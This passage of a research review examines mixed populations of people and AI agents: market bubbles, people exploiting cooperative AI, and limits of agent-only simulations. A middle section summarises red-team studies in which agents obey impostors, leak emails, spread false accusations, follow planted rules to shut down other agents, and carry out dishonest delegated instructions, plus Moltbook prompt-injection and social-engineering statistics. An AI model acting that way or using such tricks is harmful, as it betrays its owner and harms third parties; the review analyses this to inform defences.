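In the experiment, 216 men, mostly students, traded in 36 markets of six traders each. The asset paid dividends for 15 rounds, and its value fell steadily from 360. Before trading, everyone saw a cloud of words that earlier participants had used to describe how an algorithm would trade. One group was then told that all its traders were human. A second group was told that an algorithm might take part, though all its traders were human too. A third group included an algorithm so that what the second group was told was true.

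Bubbles were smaller in the all-human markets where people thought an algorithm might be trading. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that this belief reduced bubbles were 20,000 to 1. The evidence that it also made prices less volatile was much weaker, with odds of about 7 to 1. After trading, only 13 of the 72 people in that group thought an algorithm had been active, so even a suspicion may have been enough to reduce bubbles.

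Farjam and Kirchkamp offer two possible explanations for why people would be more careful when they think they may be trading against algorithms. People may find it less exciting to trade against a computer, and excitement has enlarged bubbles in other experiments. They may also expect an algorithm to trade sensibly, so they have less hope of finding someone who will overpay. The second explanation would fit an earlier experiment in which bubbles shrank after researchers reminded traders that the other traders had also answered questions about how the market worked.

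If that explanation is right, the effect depends on what traders believe about machines. Farjam and Kirchkamp's participants traded in 2014 and were given a description of algorithms based on the answers of 12 people. Traders who had watched agents inflate a price, or who thought that most agents chased trends, might buy more because they expected to resell to the agents at a profit.

The result is also not settled. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) reached the same conclusion in the published version of their study and cite a 2006 experiment in which prices followed the fundamental value more closely when people knew that algorithms were present. But Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) reported that announcing the possible presence of robots did not affect how well prices reflected value.

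Algorithms that actually trade can remove bubbles if they trade only at fundamental value. A 2013 experiment by Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa compared groups of six people with groups of one person and five programs that bought and sold at that value. No bubbles formed in the groups with programs. The person knew exactly what the programs would do, so, as Farjam and Kirchkamp point out, the result could come from the programs' trades, from knowing that they were present or from knowing their strategy.

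### People in charge of the algorithms

In most of these experiments, the researchers controlled the algorithms, but in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), the traders controlled them. They could start, stop and replace robots from a ready-made set while also trading by hand. According to the University of Melbourne's summary, *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets where people could trade only by hand.

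When robots were present, prices sometimes crashed or surged suddenly early in the sessions, which never happened when people traded only by hand. It also cost more in those early periods to buy a share and immediately sell it again. The experiment compared human markets with and without robots, so it shows that adding robots made a human market less stable at first, but not what the robots would have done without people. The results suggest that people who know algorithms are present, and can use them, may still produce bubbles of the usual size.

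These robots were not language models. Ouyang and Sui wrote in April 2026 that it was still an open question whether their findings would hold in markets with both AI and human traders. Existing experiments suggest effects in opposite directions. People might become more careful because they expect agents to be rational, while agents that would trade steadily among themselves might begin to follow trends that people start.

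The forecasting market would be a good way to test this, because one participant can move the price by a known amount. If five agents forecast 60 and one person forecasts 300, the price is about 98. The agents must then decide whether to return to 60 or treat the rise as a trend. Researchers could vary the number of agents among the six participants, as in the traffic experiment. To separate the effect of people's beliefs about the other players from the effect of the agents' forecasts, they could tell some people that they were playing with agents and others that everyone was human, regardless of the actual mix.

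## When does exploiting agents become a collective failure?

People can profit from knowing how agents behave without making the group worse off. In the traffic experiment, for example, people gained by taking the road that agents avoided, which also spread the traffic more evenly. Exploitation becomes a collective failure when many selfish choices destroy an arrangement that benefited everyone, or when a trick that works on one agent also works on thousands of others.

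People can exploit agents in several ways, which need different remedies. A driver who cuts in front of a self-driving car because it will always brake takes advantage of its cooperation. Someone who poses as an agent's owner to read the owner's email deceives it. Someone who gets an agent to send a false accusation to hundreds of people uses it to harm others. Better security would not stop the driver, because the car is working as intended. Nor would it stop an owner who orders an agent to cause harm, since the agent is obeying the right person.

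### Taking advantage of cooperative machines

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied whether people treat a cooperative machine as well as a cooperative person. In one of their games, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Points were worth money. Each participant played once and could not talk to the other player. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

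Among US participants who played second, 75% chose the equal split when a person had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. The AI had already cooperated, so they had no need to protect themselves from it. The gap was smaller in the prisoner's dilemma, where 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI. In that game, two players choose at the same time. Each earns more by being selfish whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. People also reported feeling guilty about exploiting other people but not about exploiting AI.

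This behaviour is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated both games with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 66% chose the equal split with a person and 56% with an AI. This gap could be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a weaker version of the American effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were almost identical. The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also felt more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

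Taking an AI's points hurts no one if no person would have received them. Outside the laboratory, though, an agent usually acts for somebody. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people dealing with an AI, which sometimes played for another person, made choices that reduced payoffs in all five games tested.

The trust game also shows how exploitation could become a collective failure. An agent that trusts the second player earns 70 points if the player shares and nothing otherwise, while ending the game guarantees 30. Trusting therefore earns more on average only if more than about 43% of people share (30 ÷ 70). At the American rate of 34%, an agent would average about 24 points by trusting, so an owner who cared only about earnings would stop it from trusting. At the Japanese rate of 56%, it would average about 39 points and should continue.

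If owners stopped their agents from trusting people, everyone would get 30 points. People who had been taking 100 would lose 70, and those who had always shared would lose 40. No single selfish choice would cause this, because one person hardly changes the average. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 study, gives the example of self-driving cars, which will create their own traffic jams if no one lets them in.

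### When the machine can talk and retaliate

A newer experiment found much more cooperation with an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 180 of them with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 54 with one another. In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both were selfish. If only one was selfish, that player earned 37 and the other nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so games lasted five rounds on average. Everyone played seven games and knew whether their partner was an AI.

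| Partner | Chat | How often people cooperated | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% | 45% |
| AI | Before each game | 84% | 81% |
| AI | Before each round | 85% | 83% |
| Person | Before each round | about 77% | 69% |

A single conversation before each game produced almost all of the increase. With a chat before every round, people cooperated with the AI slightly more than with one another, but this gap was no longer statistically detectable in the last three games.

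This result weakens the claim that people exploit cooperative machines in all circumstances, but it does not contradict the earlier experiments, which tested single games without conversation. Anwar and Georgalos did not include a group of people who played one another without chat, so we can't tell whether fewer people cooperated with a silent AI (49%) than would have cooperated with a silent person.

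Their AI was also harder to exploit. It nearly always began by cooperating, and then mostly copied its partner's previous choice. A player who was selfish throughout a five-round game would earn 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total. Cooperating throughout would earn 150. Against an agent that always cooperated, the selfish player would earn 185. Even without chat, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, perhaps partly because people learned that exploitation earned fewer points.

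Conversation alone may not protect an agent that never retaliates. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. They cooperated with agents designed to act fairly about as much as with people, but cooperated less with agents that were selfish or always cooperated.

The size of the chat effect is less certain than it looks in the table. Anwar and Georgalos ran the two groups that chatted with the AI in Lancaster, but ran the no-chat group and the human pairs in Birmingham. The two main comparisons, between chat and no chat and between AI and human partners, are therefore also comparisons between cities, though the researchers consider the two student populations similar. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but only 40 with another person, because the AI took time to reply.

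### Deceiving agents and using them against others

The players in these games could choose only between cooperating and being selfish. Agents with email accounts and access to files can do more damage, and people can try to manipulate them in many more ways. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents these tools. Over two weeks, twenty invited AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents, and used the models Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

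The paper describes eleven cases, one of them from after the two weeks. In several, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, carrying out most of their requests as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. One agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to reveal an identification number in an email but then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. One agent recognized an impostor who used its owner's name in an existing conversation, but it accepted the same false identity in a new one.

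Some of these tricks also affected third parties. An outsider persuaded an agent to adopt written rules that the outsider could later change. After new rules appeared, the agent removed people from a chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the rules to a second agent without anyone telling it to. This could have let the outsider influence that agent too, though Shapira and colleagues don't report that it followed the rules. In another case, a researcher posing as an agent's owner got the agent to email its contacts a false accusation about a named person. Several of the contacts soon asked about it.

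These cases show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, selected cases to illustrate them, and state that they did not aim to estimate a failure rate. They counted at least ten serious security breaches but did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Ten breaches in 20 attempts would mean the agents were very easy to deceive, while ten in 2,000 would mean they were fairly robust.

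They also describe five cases in which agents resisted. One refused more than 14 variations of the same attack, and another would not forge the sender of an email even after a researcher insisted it was a harmless exercise. Their agents had unusually broad permissions, such as the ability to run any command on their own machines. An agent with fewer permissions could be just as gullible but do less harm.

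### When the owner wants the agent to cheat

An agent can also harm others while serving its owner faithfully. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. People used the machines to cheat more when they could set a general goal, such as maximising profit, than when they had to specify what the machine should do. A general goal lets someone benefit from a lie without having to state it.

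Language models also carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Explicitly prohibiting cheating on the specific task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. People can therefore limit dishonesty by refusing such instructions, and replacing them with AI agents removes some of that protection.

When many people delegate to agents, individual lies could add up to a collective failure. Suppose insurance customers tell their agents to get the largest possible payout, and many agents exaggerate the damage. Each false claim costs the insurer little, but together they could raise premiums for everyone, including honest customers. A simulation that instructs every agent to report truthfully would miss this, as would a test of whether agents resist outsiders.

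### What the attacks on Moltbook show

Moltbook, the forum for agents, offers a much larger set of attempts to manipulate agents than the case studies. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days around Moltbook's launch and flagged 15,915 attacks. They report that 31.9% of these were social engineering (manipulating a target through persuasion or false pretences) and 3.7% were prompt injection (writing text so that an agent treats it as an instruction).

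Those two categories add up to only 35.6%. The largest category, which the paper's abstract omits, was "API injection" at 61.5%, presumably text meant to make agents send commands to other software. Zhang and colleagues conclude that social engineering far outperforms prompt injection, but the percentages count flagged attempts, not successes, so a rarely used method could still have worked more often.

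Even the counts of attacks are uncertain, because a program flagged them by looking for patterns in the text, and a pattern can match a joke, a warning or a discussion of an attack as well as an attack. The paper's example of prompt injection is a post about a flaw in Moltbook's vote counting, with code that demonstrated it. The post could help someone cheat, but the flaw was in the website, and the post didn't slip instructions to agents. The example of social engineering is a post that urged agents to break free of human control. It may be an attempt at manipulation, but its popularity doesn't show that any agent broke a rule because of it.

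Agents' replies are also weak evidence that an attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of responses to attacks as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, while 17.0% discussed the attack as a philosophical idea. An agent that agrees with an attack in a reply may not go on to do anything harmful. More than half of all comments on the site were exact copies of other comments, so many replies may not have been reactions to what the post said.

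The claim that hostile posts attracted six times as much engagement refers to their average score, which was 309.3 points compared with 51.3 for normal posts. Hostile posts received only about twice as many comments (8.0 compared with 3.8).

A few posts can strongly affect an average score. The four highest-scoring posts, which Zhang and colleagues describe as social engineering or similar content, had about 2.77 million points between them. Other averages in the paper put the average score of all posts at about 62, which is possible only if about 4% of posts, or roughly 5,600, counted as attacks. Those attack posts would have about 1.74 million points in total, so the average for attacks can include at most two of the top four posts. If it includes two, the remaining attack posts averaged only about 50 to 80 points, not far above normal posts. If it includes none, hostile posts were popular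 even without the top four.

The highest scores may not measure popularity. The top post had 730,718 points, nearly 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. Registered agents outside the dataset could have voted, but the flaw in the vote counting could also have let someone inflate the totals. The study therefore shows that people or their agents posted many texts that looked hostile and that a few of these scored very high, but not which kind of attack was most effective.

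### How one weakness becomes a collective failure

Suppose people try 50 different tricks on a population of 1,000 agents, each of which controls $100. Each trick independently has a 5% chance of working. If each success takes the full $100 from only one agent, a different one each time, the expected loss is 50 × 5% × $100, or $250.

Now suppose all the agents have the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one works on all, and people copy the first success until they have emptied every account. The chance that all 50 tricks fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, so the chance of losing the full $100,000 is 92.3% and the expected loss is about $92,300. That is about 370 times the expected loss in the previous case, although each trick is no more likely to work.

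Exploiting agents becomes a collective failure only when the agents share a weakness and people copy the trick that exploits it. Copying a successful trick would achieve little if the agents had different weaknesses. Even with a shared weakness, the loss would stay at $250 if nobody repeated the trick.

The large figure also depends heavily on the assumptions that nobody intervenes, that copying takes no effort, and that a trick which works once keeps working.

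| What happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Each success affects one agent | $250 |
| All agents share each weakness, and people copy the first success everywhere | $92,300 |
| The same, but someone stops the copying after 100 agents have lost their money | $9,230 |
| The same as the second row, but the 50 tricks all work or all fail together | $5,000 |
| Five groups of 200 agents have different weaknesses, and people try ten tricks on each group | $40,100 |

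The fourth row matters because real tricks often resemble one another. An agent that recognises one impostor may recognise similar ones, so 50 attempts may amount to far fewer independent chances. In the last row, variety lowers the expected loss because attackers have to divide their attempts among the groups. If they tried all 50 tricks on every group, the expected loss would return to $92,300, though they would still be less likely to empty every account.

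Agents that run on the same model don't always share a weakness. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher asked two agents with the same model and the same owner to move a file. One complied and the other refused. A population of similar agents may therefore lose less than the example suggests, but people can still profit from copying a trick that works on only half of them.

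A successful trick can be easy to copy, since one person with many agents could repeat it without recruiting anyone. Zhang and colleagues found an identical message about creating a cryptocurrency token posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names. They also found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or matching names, among 13.7% of agents.

The agents in the example would lose nothing if nobody tried any tricks, so on an addition comparison people cause the whole loss. But agents could in principle find and copy the tricks themselves. People's contribution would then be only the loss beyond what the agents would have caused, perhaps because people thought of different tricks or had more reason to steal.

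### People who report what they find

The same curiosity that leads people to exploit agents can make agents safer. The researchers in Shapira and colleagues' study broke into agents so that they could publish the weaknesses. After finding that an impostor could fool an agent by changing a display name, they suggested that agents check the owner's permanent account number. Several people had tried to impersonate the owner before anyone found a way, so using many testers can reveal faults that one careful tester would miss.

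A shared weakness also makes a report more valuable, because one correction can protect every agent. In the example, suppose half the people who discover a working trick report it, and the operator fixes the fault before anyone uses it. Each trick's chance of causing harm then falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the expected loss falls from $92,300 to about $71,800. If nine in ten report what they find, the expected loss falls to about $22,200.

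Reporting has a limited effect because a thief needs only one working trick, while the people reporting faults have to find all of them. Even if nine in ten people who find a trick report it, the loss is about 89 times the $250 that people could take if each success affected only one agent. Reporting works better if honest testers try the tricks before the agents control any money.

The way people report a fault also matters. The Moltbook post about vote counting showed the site's operators what to fix, but it also gave every reader the code to exploit the flaw. A private report would have given the operators time to respond first, but if they had ignored it, users would not have known that the scores were unreliable.

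Agents may spread warnings as well as bad practices. After the request to move a file, the agent that had refused told the other that the researcher was probably testing both of them. The second agent then said it would stop complying with such requests from her. Their owner had asked them to check their email, but nobody had told them to compare their experiences of her. If agents shared warnings like this reliably, a trick that worked on one could stop working on the rest before people had time to copy it. But in another case, an impostor claimed that someone had stolen an account. Two agents relied on that same account to identify the impostor, and reassured each other that they had done so correctly. They happened to be right, but agents that share a faulty way of checking could spread a false warning.

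## Which failures do agent-only simulations understate, and which do they overstate?

If researchers simulated the 1,000 accounts in the last example with only honest agents, nobody would try a trick and no account would lose money. That result would be accurate for a system that outsiders can't reach, but badly wrong for accounts that anyone can contact.

Some researchers use agent-only simulations to predict a population that will contain only agents, such as the monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators that share a wireless channel in a hospital ward. Leaving people out is correct in that case, though the simulation can still be wrong for other reasons, for example because the real devices run a different model. Other researchers use these simulations to predict a market, a forum or a bank that people also use. Leaving people out then causes error, even if the simulated agents are exact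 copies of the real ones.

### When only agents compete

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, by the physicist Neil Johnson, has the first purpose. Seven agents built on small language models repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points, that can serve between one and six of them at a time. If the resource can serve everyone who tries, those agents gain a point and the ones that held back lose one. If too many try, the agents that held back gain the point instead. The agents don't know the capacity and see only how many tried in recent rounds, and their language models forecast the next number.

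Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At the simplest level, identical agents in effect toss a biased coin. At higher levels, the population mixes different models, the agents learn from their results, and finally they join groups whose members have a similar tendency to follow or defy their forecasts.

When the resource could serve only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. By the formula for coin tosses, the simplest population would do so in about 26%. With room for five, the simplest agents would overload it about 36% of the time, while the most sophisticated almost never did. The sophisticated population overloaded the resource less often than the simplest only when capacity was above about half the number of agents. Johnson attributes this to group size, because the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent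 on its own. Three agents acting together overload a resource that can serve two, but not one that can serve four.

The comparison favors the simple agents more than it appears to, because their coin comes up "try" with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, and whoever sets it must know both numbers. At high capacity, some of the sophisticated agents' success comes from leaving places empty, since grouping kept the average number of attempts at three or four even when there was room for more. Johnson programmed the grouping mechanism separately, so the study doesn't show that agents would form groups unprompted.

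Johnson argues that designers can know the ratio of capacity to agents before any device ships and choose the software accordingly, but this requires knowing who else will use the resource. Suppose seven cars with agents share four charging points, a ratio of 0.57, which favours sophisticated agents. If three people who manage their own charging also arrive, ten cars compete for four points and the ratio falls to 0.4. If the three extra cars affected the agents as much as three more agents would, a city that relied on the all-agent result would have installed the wrong software.

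### Harm that neither group causes alone

We can split the harm in a population that includes people into three parts:

deployed harm = agent-only harm + harm people cause directly + interaction

When agents and people both act, the total harm is the sum of agent-only harm (what agents would cause if people did nothing), the harm people would cause directly if agents did nothing, and the remainder, called the interaction. The interaction can be negative, for example if people stop some of the agents' mistakes.

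In the bank example from the beginning, agents withdrew 15% of deposits and people withdrew another 25.5%, so the bank lost 40.5%. If people would have ignored the false signal without the agents, their withdrawals were entirely a response to the agents, and the three parts are 15, 0 and 25.5. If people would have withdrawn the same amount anyway, the parts are 15, 25.5 and 0. An agent-only study finds 15% in both cases. A human-only study measures how people respond to the signal, but not to agents' withdrawals. Adding the two results gives the right total in the second case but misses more than half of the outflow in the first. Only a study of people and agents together can show which case applies.

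An interaction can arise even when nobody reacts to anyone else. If agents withdraw 15% of deposits and people, responding only to the original rumour, withdraw 17%, a bank that can pay out 25% would survive either withdrawal alone but not both. The two amounts simply add up, so the interaction is zero when measured in money withdrawn, even though it accounts for all the harm when measured in bank failures.

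People and agents also change their behaviour when they work together. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, agents used a more varied vocabulary and searched more effectively when they worked with people, and people made more unique guesses when agents were present. Recordings of the agents working only with each other would not have shown this benefit.

The sum applies when people are added to a group of agents. In a group of fixed size, people can only replace agents, so the nearest equivalent to the interaction is the difference between the mixed group's result and a weighted average of the results for all-agent and all-human groups. In the traffic experiment, rooms with 15 agents and five people averaged 71 minutes, which is 16.5 minutes less than the weighted average of 87.5.

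### The likely direction of the error

An agent-only simulation understates a failure if the harm would be larger with people present, and overstates it if the harm would be smaller. Which of these happens can depend on whether people join the agents or replace some of them.

| Failure | Addition comparison (people join) | Replacement comparison (people take agents' places) | Strength of evidence |
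|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep congestion | About right for the agents' own delays, by calculation | Overstated | Moderate: one experiment with mixed groups, using one model |
| Bubbles | Unknown | Understated with models that price accurately, overstated with models that form larger bubbles than people | Moderate for separate markets of people and agents, very little for mixed ones |
| Bank runs | Probably understated | Unknown | Weak: theory, a poll and runs without AI agents |
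| Spread of falsehoods | Probably understated | Unknown | Weak: a few cases, some with uncertain authorship |
| Exploitation by people | Understated | Unknown | Good that it happens, weak on how much harm it does |
| False consensus | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: the main mixed-group experiment had no right answer and no all-agent group |

The pattern in this table may partly reflect which comparisons researchers have chosen, so it doesn't show that people usually make failures worse. The evidence for all three failures that simulations seem to understate comes from addition comparisons, in which people bring extra money, readers or attackers and so create more ways for harm to grow. The clearest overstatement comes from a replacement comparison. The "unknown" entries for runs and falsehoods could also turn out to be overstatements.

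The entry for exploitation gives only the direction of the error, because existing studies don't show how much real attackers would take.

False consensus is the least certain case. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by De Marzo and colleagues in which conformity led individually well-behaved agents to behave badly as a group. The preprint doesn't show whether people would resist such agreement or join it.

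Whether agent-only simulations overstate or understate a given failure can depend on the task. In the laboratory trading experiment, agents and finance professionals both rarely herded. In a simulation of Reddit, however, early likes and dislikes swayed agents more than people, according to *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of studies that use language models to imitate human society. An agent-only simulation might therefore exaggerate herding on a forum but not in a market.

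### A rule that matters only with slow traders

Leaving people out of a simulation can also make a useful remedy look pointless. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, tested this in a simulated prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Ten traders had strong agents acting for them, ten had weak ones, and ten slow traders had no agents and acted in only 30% of the steps.

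The researchers compared continuous trading, in which agents acted before slow traders in every step, with batch clearing, in which the market collected each step's orders and filled them all at one price. In 40 simulated worlds, batch clearing made prices more accurate and turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2. With agents alone, the two rules gave the same results, so an agent-only simulation would not have shown any reason to prefer either.

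Batch clearing no longer protected slow traders when Claude models replaced the programmed agents. Chen, Peng and colleagues repeated the test in six worlds with two Claude models, which read invented news stories and estimated the probabilities. Batch clearing still improved the market's overall score, but the slow traders' profit fell by about 0.8, though this estimate is quite uncertain. The Claude models held more moderate beliefs than the programmed agents, so they were less likely to push prices far before slow traders could act.

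Nobody has run this test with real people. The slow traders are simple programs, and the researchers chose how often they trade and what they know. The simulation is good evidence that the best rule can depend on who is in the market, but it can't show whether batch clearing would protect an exchange's customers.

### Can simulated people fill the gap?

Researchers could replace the slow traders' simple program with simulated people like the depositors described earlier. Their behavior would be more complicated, but it might not match how real people behave.

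Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of people. In each round, every participant chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything.

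The researchers tried nine models, which cooperated at very different rates, and continued with a version of Llama 4, which matched people most closely in a grid where most participants had four neighbours. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. The model also reproduced the experiment's main finding, that cooperation was about as common in the grid as in an uneven network where some participants had up to 16 neighbours.

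The match was much poorer for individuals. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of participants' cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | People's average | People's spread | Model's average | Model's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours throughout | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, same neighbours throughout | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
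| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The simulated participants varied less than people in all four arrangements, and far less in three. Even their averages only roughly matched those of people, although the researchers had chosen this model because its results were close to the human results in the first arrangement.

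The model also reacted to its neighbours differently from people. In the fixed grid, its probability of cooperating again after a cooperative round typically differed by about 40 percentage points from that of a person whose neighbours had behaved the same way. This gap fell to about 26 points when the researchers made a fifth of the participants choose at random. The group's behaviour over time therefore looked human even though its individual members did not behave like people.

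### Passing one test and failing the next

A simulation can match people under one set of conditions and fail under another because different rules can produce the same total. Suppose 100 depositors hear a rumour. Twenty withdraw at once, and the other 80 will withdraw only if they see at least 30 withdrawals, so the run stops at 20. A researcher simulates them with 100 copies of a model that each have a 20% chance of withdrawing, whatever the others do. About 20 withdraw, so the simulation appears to work.

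If 15 agents also withdraw on the same rumour, the 80 patient people see 35 withdrawals and follow, so everyone withdraws. In the simulation, still only about 20 of the 100 depositors withdraw. The simulation fails in the case the researcher needs it for, because introducing agents changes the conditions. Kazinnik's simulated depositors matched some patterns among real ones, but those real depositors were not responding to AI agents.

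Similarly, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues think a model that matches group-level results may help forecast a total under conditions close to the original experiment. But to predict how people will respond to new incentives or interventions, a model also needs to get individual differences and decision rules right.

Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies do not reach the first test. Of the 35 they reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the simulated behaviour seemed believable, and another seven used them as their main check. Some used a language model to judge language-model output. Most reported only one run, although the same model can answer differently each time.

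Larooij and Törnberg's standard is operational validity, meaning that a simulation is accurate enough for its intended purpose. A study of how a social media algorithm affects what people share should therefore compare its sharing patterns with real ones, rather than show that the simulated posts sound human. They repeat the earlier objection that a model may reproduce published results from memory, and add that models can behave erratically in situations unlike their training data. A bank run started by AI agents would be such a situation.

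The review's search ended in March 2025, so it doesn't describe current practice, and only one person classified its studies. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' study is a much more demanding test than most of those in the review, but the study's results still support the concern that a plausible group outcome can hide a poor model of people.

Small changes to the instructions can also alter a simulation's results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2 to be strategic and maximise its payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They wrote the same description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Cooperation rates differed by 76 percentage points between two of these formats, with 30 runs for each. The same change moved another model's rate by only one point. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found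 consistent results when they varied the background they gave their simulated participants, so the problem doesn't affect every model or every change in wording.

If the language model stands in for a person, a large effect of formatting is an error, because the format of a description doesn't change how cooperative the person is. If the model represents a real AI agent, the effect may be real, since operators write instructions in many formats and their agents may behave differently as a result. An agent-only simulation should therefore use a realistic variety of instructions. A single format could make the simulated agents look more alike, or better behaved, than the agents people actually use.

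Ye and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to the claim. A simulation that suggests a possibility needs modest checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that guides policy needs the most. By that standard, simulated people are already useful for finding situations where people and agents might make each other's errors worse, but measuring how much worse requires real people.

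### An experiment that could measure the interaction

Researchers could do this with a fictional bank and real participants who play for small sums. Each group's bank would have 30 equal accounts, and any account without an active owner would stay untouched. The bank would therefore be the same size in every group, and removing people would always mean leaving their money idle.

| What stays fixed | Active agents | Active people | What the groups measure |
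|---|---|---|---|
| 20 active participants | 20, 15, 10, 5 or 0 | 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | Whether a person does more or less harm than an agent in the same position |
| Ten agents | 10 | 0, 5, 10 or 20 | How the outflow changes when people join |
| No agents | 0 | 5, 10 or 20 | What people would do anyway |

Researchers would find the interaction for ten people by subtracting the outflow from ten agents alone and the outflow from ten people alone from the outflow with ten agents and ten people together. The intermediate mixtures are necessary because a study with only all-human and all-agent groups would miss a peak or dip between them. Hemmatian and colleagues predict that group performance rises and then falls as the share of agents grows, while Chen, Liu and colleagues found the weakest consensus in the middle of their range.

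Researchers should assign people to groups at random to avoid the link between arrival time and group composition in the traffic experiment. Ezaki and colleagues also did not tell their agents that people were playing. Telling half the agents would show whether this knowledge changes what they do. Researchers should also keep the pattern of contacts the same in every group, because *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) cites evidence that a network's structure affects which stories its members come to share.

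Experiments should include some groups in which a different AI model takes the place of people. Without this control, researchers could credit people with an effect that any unfamiliar partner would have had. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* reports that mixing Gemini 2.5 with GPT-5.1 had a benefit similar to that of mixing agents with people, though overall performance was lower.

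### Separating people's roles and losses

A person who both withdraws money and posts rumours could enlarge a run in either way, so each role needs its own test. With ten agents and ten people throughout, researchers could change only what people are allowed to do:

- manage their own accounts
- post messages without touching any money
- manage their accounts with advice from the agents' model
- approve or refuse the agents' withdrawals
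- write the agents' instructions
- earn a reward for tricking agents into withdrawing

Combining the roles afterwards would show whether they reinforce one another. For instance, rumours might have little effect until other people can act on them.

The results should list the losses of people, of the agents' owners and of the bank separately. In some mixed rooms of the traffic experiment, people gained and agents lost, but the average trip concealed this. Chen, Peng and colleagues go further and propose that a new market design should leave no person worse off than a stated reference point, such as their result in the existing market.

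People's own judgments of how well they did are an unreliable measure of their losses. Chen, Peng and colleagues cite Project Deal, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which Claude agents traded goods on people's behalf. The same bike sold for $65 when a stronger model handled the sale and $38 when a weaker one did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically.

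### Cost, ethics and rare failures

The table of groups contains ten combinations, which together need 90 people. Running each combination 20 times would take 1,800 people, or $27,000 if each received $15, not counting any tests of separate roles. Fewer repetitions would save money but might leave the estimate of the interaction too uncertain to be useful. That estimate combines three averages, so if all groups vary equally, its margin of error is about 1.7 times that of a single average. Matching the precision of a single average would take three times as many groups of each kind.

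Simulations are not always much cheaper than experiments with people. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that testing a modest range of settings would take 1,000 runs with 100 agents each. At the June 2025 prices they give, this would cost $5,000 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100,000 with a more capable one. (They give $500,000 for the second, which doesn't match the $100 per run they calculate.) Prices change quickly, but researchers who run a less thorough simulation to save money may save little compared with a small human experiment.

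Researchers cannot ethically spread a false rumour about a real bank. In an experiment with a fictional bank, participants can consent in advance, leave when they want, risk none of their own money and learn afterwards which messages were false. But losing part of a $15 payment is less frightening than losing savings, so the experiment might understate panic.

Rare failures are harder to study. If a run occurred in 1% of groups, 20 groups would have only about an 18% chance of including one, and researchers would need 299 groups for a 95% chance. Seeing no runs in 20 groups would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 14%.

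Researchers can learn more by starting each session close to the tipping point. They could show people 5, 10 or 15 withdrawals and record how many of them then withdraw. They could then build a simulation from these reactions and run it thousands of times at little cost. To test the simulation, they would use it to predict the results for groups they had not yet tried, such as 10 agents with 20 people, and then run sessions with those groups. If the predictions held, the simulation could estimate how far an agent's error would spread once people had seen it. To estimate how often such errors occur, researchers would need records from real banks and platforms.
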